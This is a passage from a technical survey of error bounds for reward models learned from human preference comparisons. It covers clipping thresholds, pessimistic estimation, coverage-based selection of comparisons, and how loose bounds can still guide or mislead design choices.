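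$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\,a}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{C_\chi\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big]}_{\text{clipping}},\qquad a=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mk}}.$$

$L$ is the mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution. $C_\chi$ is the root mean square, over the same distribution, of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the data. If the policy gives only answers that together make up 4% of the data, in the same relative proportions, then $C_\chi=5$.

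The reward-shift term dominates in an example with 1,000 prompts, four answers each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=5$ and $\delta=0.05$. The sampling term is 0.14. A root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 with $C_\chi=5$ gives a reward-shift term of 0.5. If 2% of the log-ratios exceed the threshold by 10 on average, clipping adds 0.02. The total is 0.66 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Evaluating on more prompts cannot bring it below 0.52, but collecting new preference data from the current policy could, by reducing $C_\chi$. In practice $L$ is hard to measure, because comparisons do not determine the true reward's absolute level.

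This bounds only the evaluation error. Bounding the sub-optimality gap would also require the same bound for the optimal policy, whose $C_\chi$ may be much larger or infinite. The bound also assumes that the engineer fixed the policy before the evaluation. If the engineer instead uses the same prompts to choose among 20 checkpoints, the sampling term rises from 0.14 to 0.19 under a version of the theorem for data-dependent policies.

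Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the clipping threshold from this bound. Raising $\tau$ increases the sampling term at rate $2\beta a$ and reduces the clipping term at rate $\beta\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)$. The two rates are equal when the share of clipped values is $2a$. This share is 14% in the example and would be 1.4% with 100,000 prompts. The rule minimises the bound on the evaluation error but does not guarantee the best training.

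### What simulations can confirm

An upper bound covers every problem in a class, so no finite set of experiments can confirm it. One counterexample could refute it, but only if the theorem specifies its constants. Otherwise experiments can test only how the error changes with quantities such as $n$, $d$ or $H$.

In the simulation where the plain estimate fails and the pessimistic one succeeds, Zhu and colleagues use the same four actions as in their proof. The actions have features $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and their true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. One comparison is between the second and third actions, and all the others are between the first two. As in the earlier three-action example, the answer to that one comparison is wrong with probability 0.27. When it is wrong, a learner that uses the plain estimate chooses one of the two worst actions and loses at least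 1.

The fourth action is the best, but no comparison includes it. Its lead over the third action equals the first action's lead over the second, which can be estimated from the many comparisons between those two. The pessimistic learner can therefore find the fourth action by using the third as its baseline. The simulation confirms that the failure occurs and that pessimism can prevent it. It does not vary the horizon or the reward range, or show how often real datasets are this lopsided.

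Guoxi Chen and colleagues tested a rule, based on their bound, for choosing comparisons. The rule picks the pairs that most increase the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, computed from the gradients of the current reward model, to improve coverage in the direction where it is weakest. On HalfCheetah, they trained a reward network with 84 parameters on 100 artificial preferences, then added 50 samples chosen either at random or by the rule. They measured accuracy on 10,000 preferences.

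| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 initial samples | 73.4% | 0.57 |
| 50 more, chosen at random | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| 50 more, chosen by the rule | 96.4% | 0.99 |

A policy trained on the last of these reward models also came closer to one trained on the true reward. This is good evidence for the rule in this task, but it does not test the size of the bound. For 84 parameters and 150 comparisons, even the simpler linear formula with the smallest possible link constant, 4, allows a root-mean-square error of 3.7 in reward differences. With an error that large, the model could predict a 98% preference for one of two equally good options. The experiment also compared single steps, so it does not measure how errors grow with the horizon.

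### Can a loose bound guide design?

A bound can be far too large and still rank options correctly. If $\kappa$ multiplies the bound for every possible set of comparisons, it does not change which set gives the smallest bound. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst, and the HalfCheetah result supports this kind of rule. Their bound also shows that the learner should be pessimistic in directions with few comparisons. But pessimism cannot replace missing data, as Guoxi Chen and colleagues show with an example in which the best trajectory depends on a feature that no comparison contains, and the pessimistic learner never chooses that trajectory.

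The argument fails when the looseness differs between options. Take two pairs whose feature differences point in the same direction, with returns that differ by 1 in one pair and by 10 in the other. The pair with the larger difference adds 100 times as much to $\Sigma$, so a rule based on $\Sigma$ alone selects it. But people almost always give the same answer about that pair, so one answer about it provides only about 1/43 as much Fisher information about the reward coefficients as an answer about the closer pair. Weighting each pair by the slope of the preference curve at its estimated difference would correct the rule.

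Comparing upper bounds can also lead a reader to choose the less accurate learning method. Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to learn from people's rankings of $K$ answers. One method fits the probability of the whole ranking, and the other splits the ranking into pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. The whole-ranking method is more accurate in large samples. It also had the smaller error in simulations with four and nine answers, and its advantage was larger with nine. Yet its error bound contains an extra factor of $K^2$, which is 81 for nine answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose analysis.

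Worst-case assumptions also affect Tang and colleagues' advice on how many answers to generate per prompt. If processing a new prompt takes $c$ times the resources of generating one more answer, minimising their sampling term gives $c^{2/3}$ answers per prompt, or four for $c=8$. Their refined rule uses the actual variances and gives $\sqrt{c\,\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}/\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}$, where $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance between answers to the same prompt and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance between the averages of different prompts. For $c=8$, this is between five and six answers if $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is four times $\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}$, and one if it is an eighth of $\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}$.

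The experiments with the sign-based method show how pessimistic a worst-case rate can be. The theory requires many votes and large batches, but Zhang and Ying used a single pair of trajectories per update, $N=D=1$. Their policy network has more than 4,000 parameters, so the factor $\sqrt p$ alone exceeds 60 and the bound is too loose to be useful. The method still learned well. They attribute this to the mostly deterministic transitions in these simulations, which make one trajectory informative about a policy, and to rewards regular enough for single comparisons to indicate the right direction for an update.
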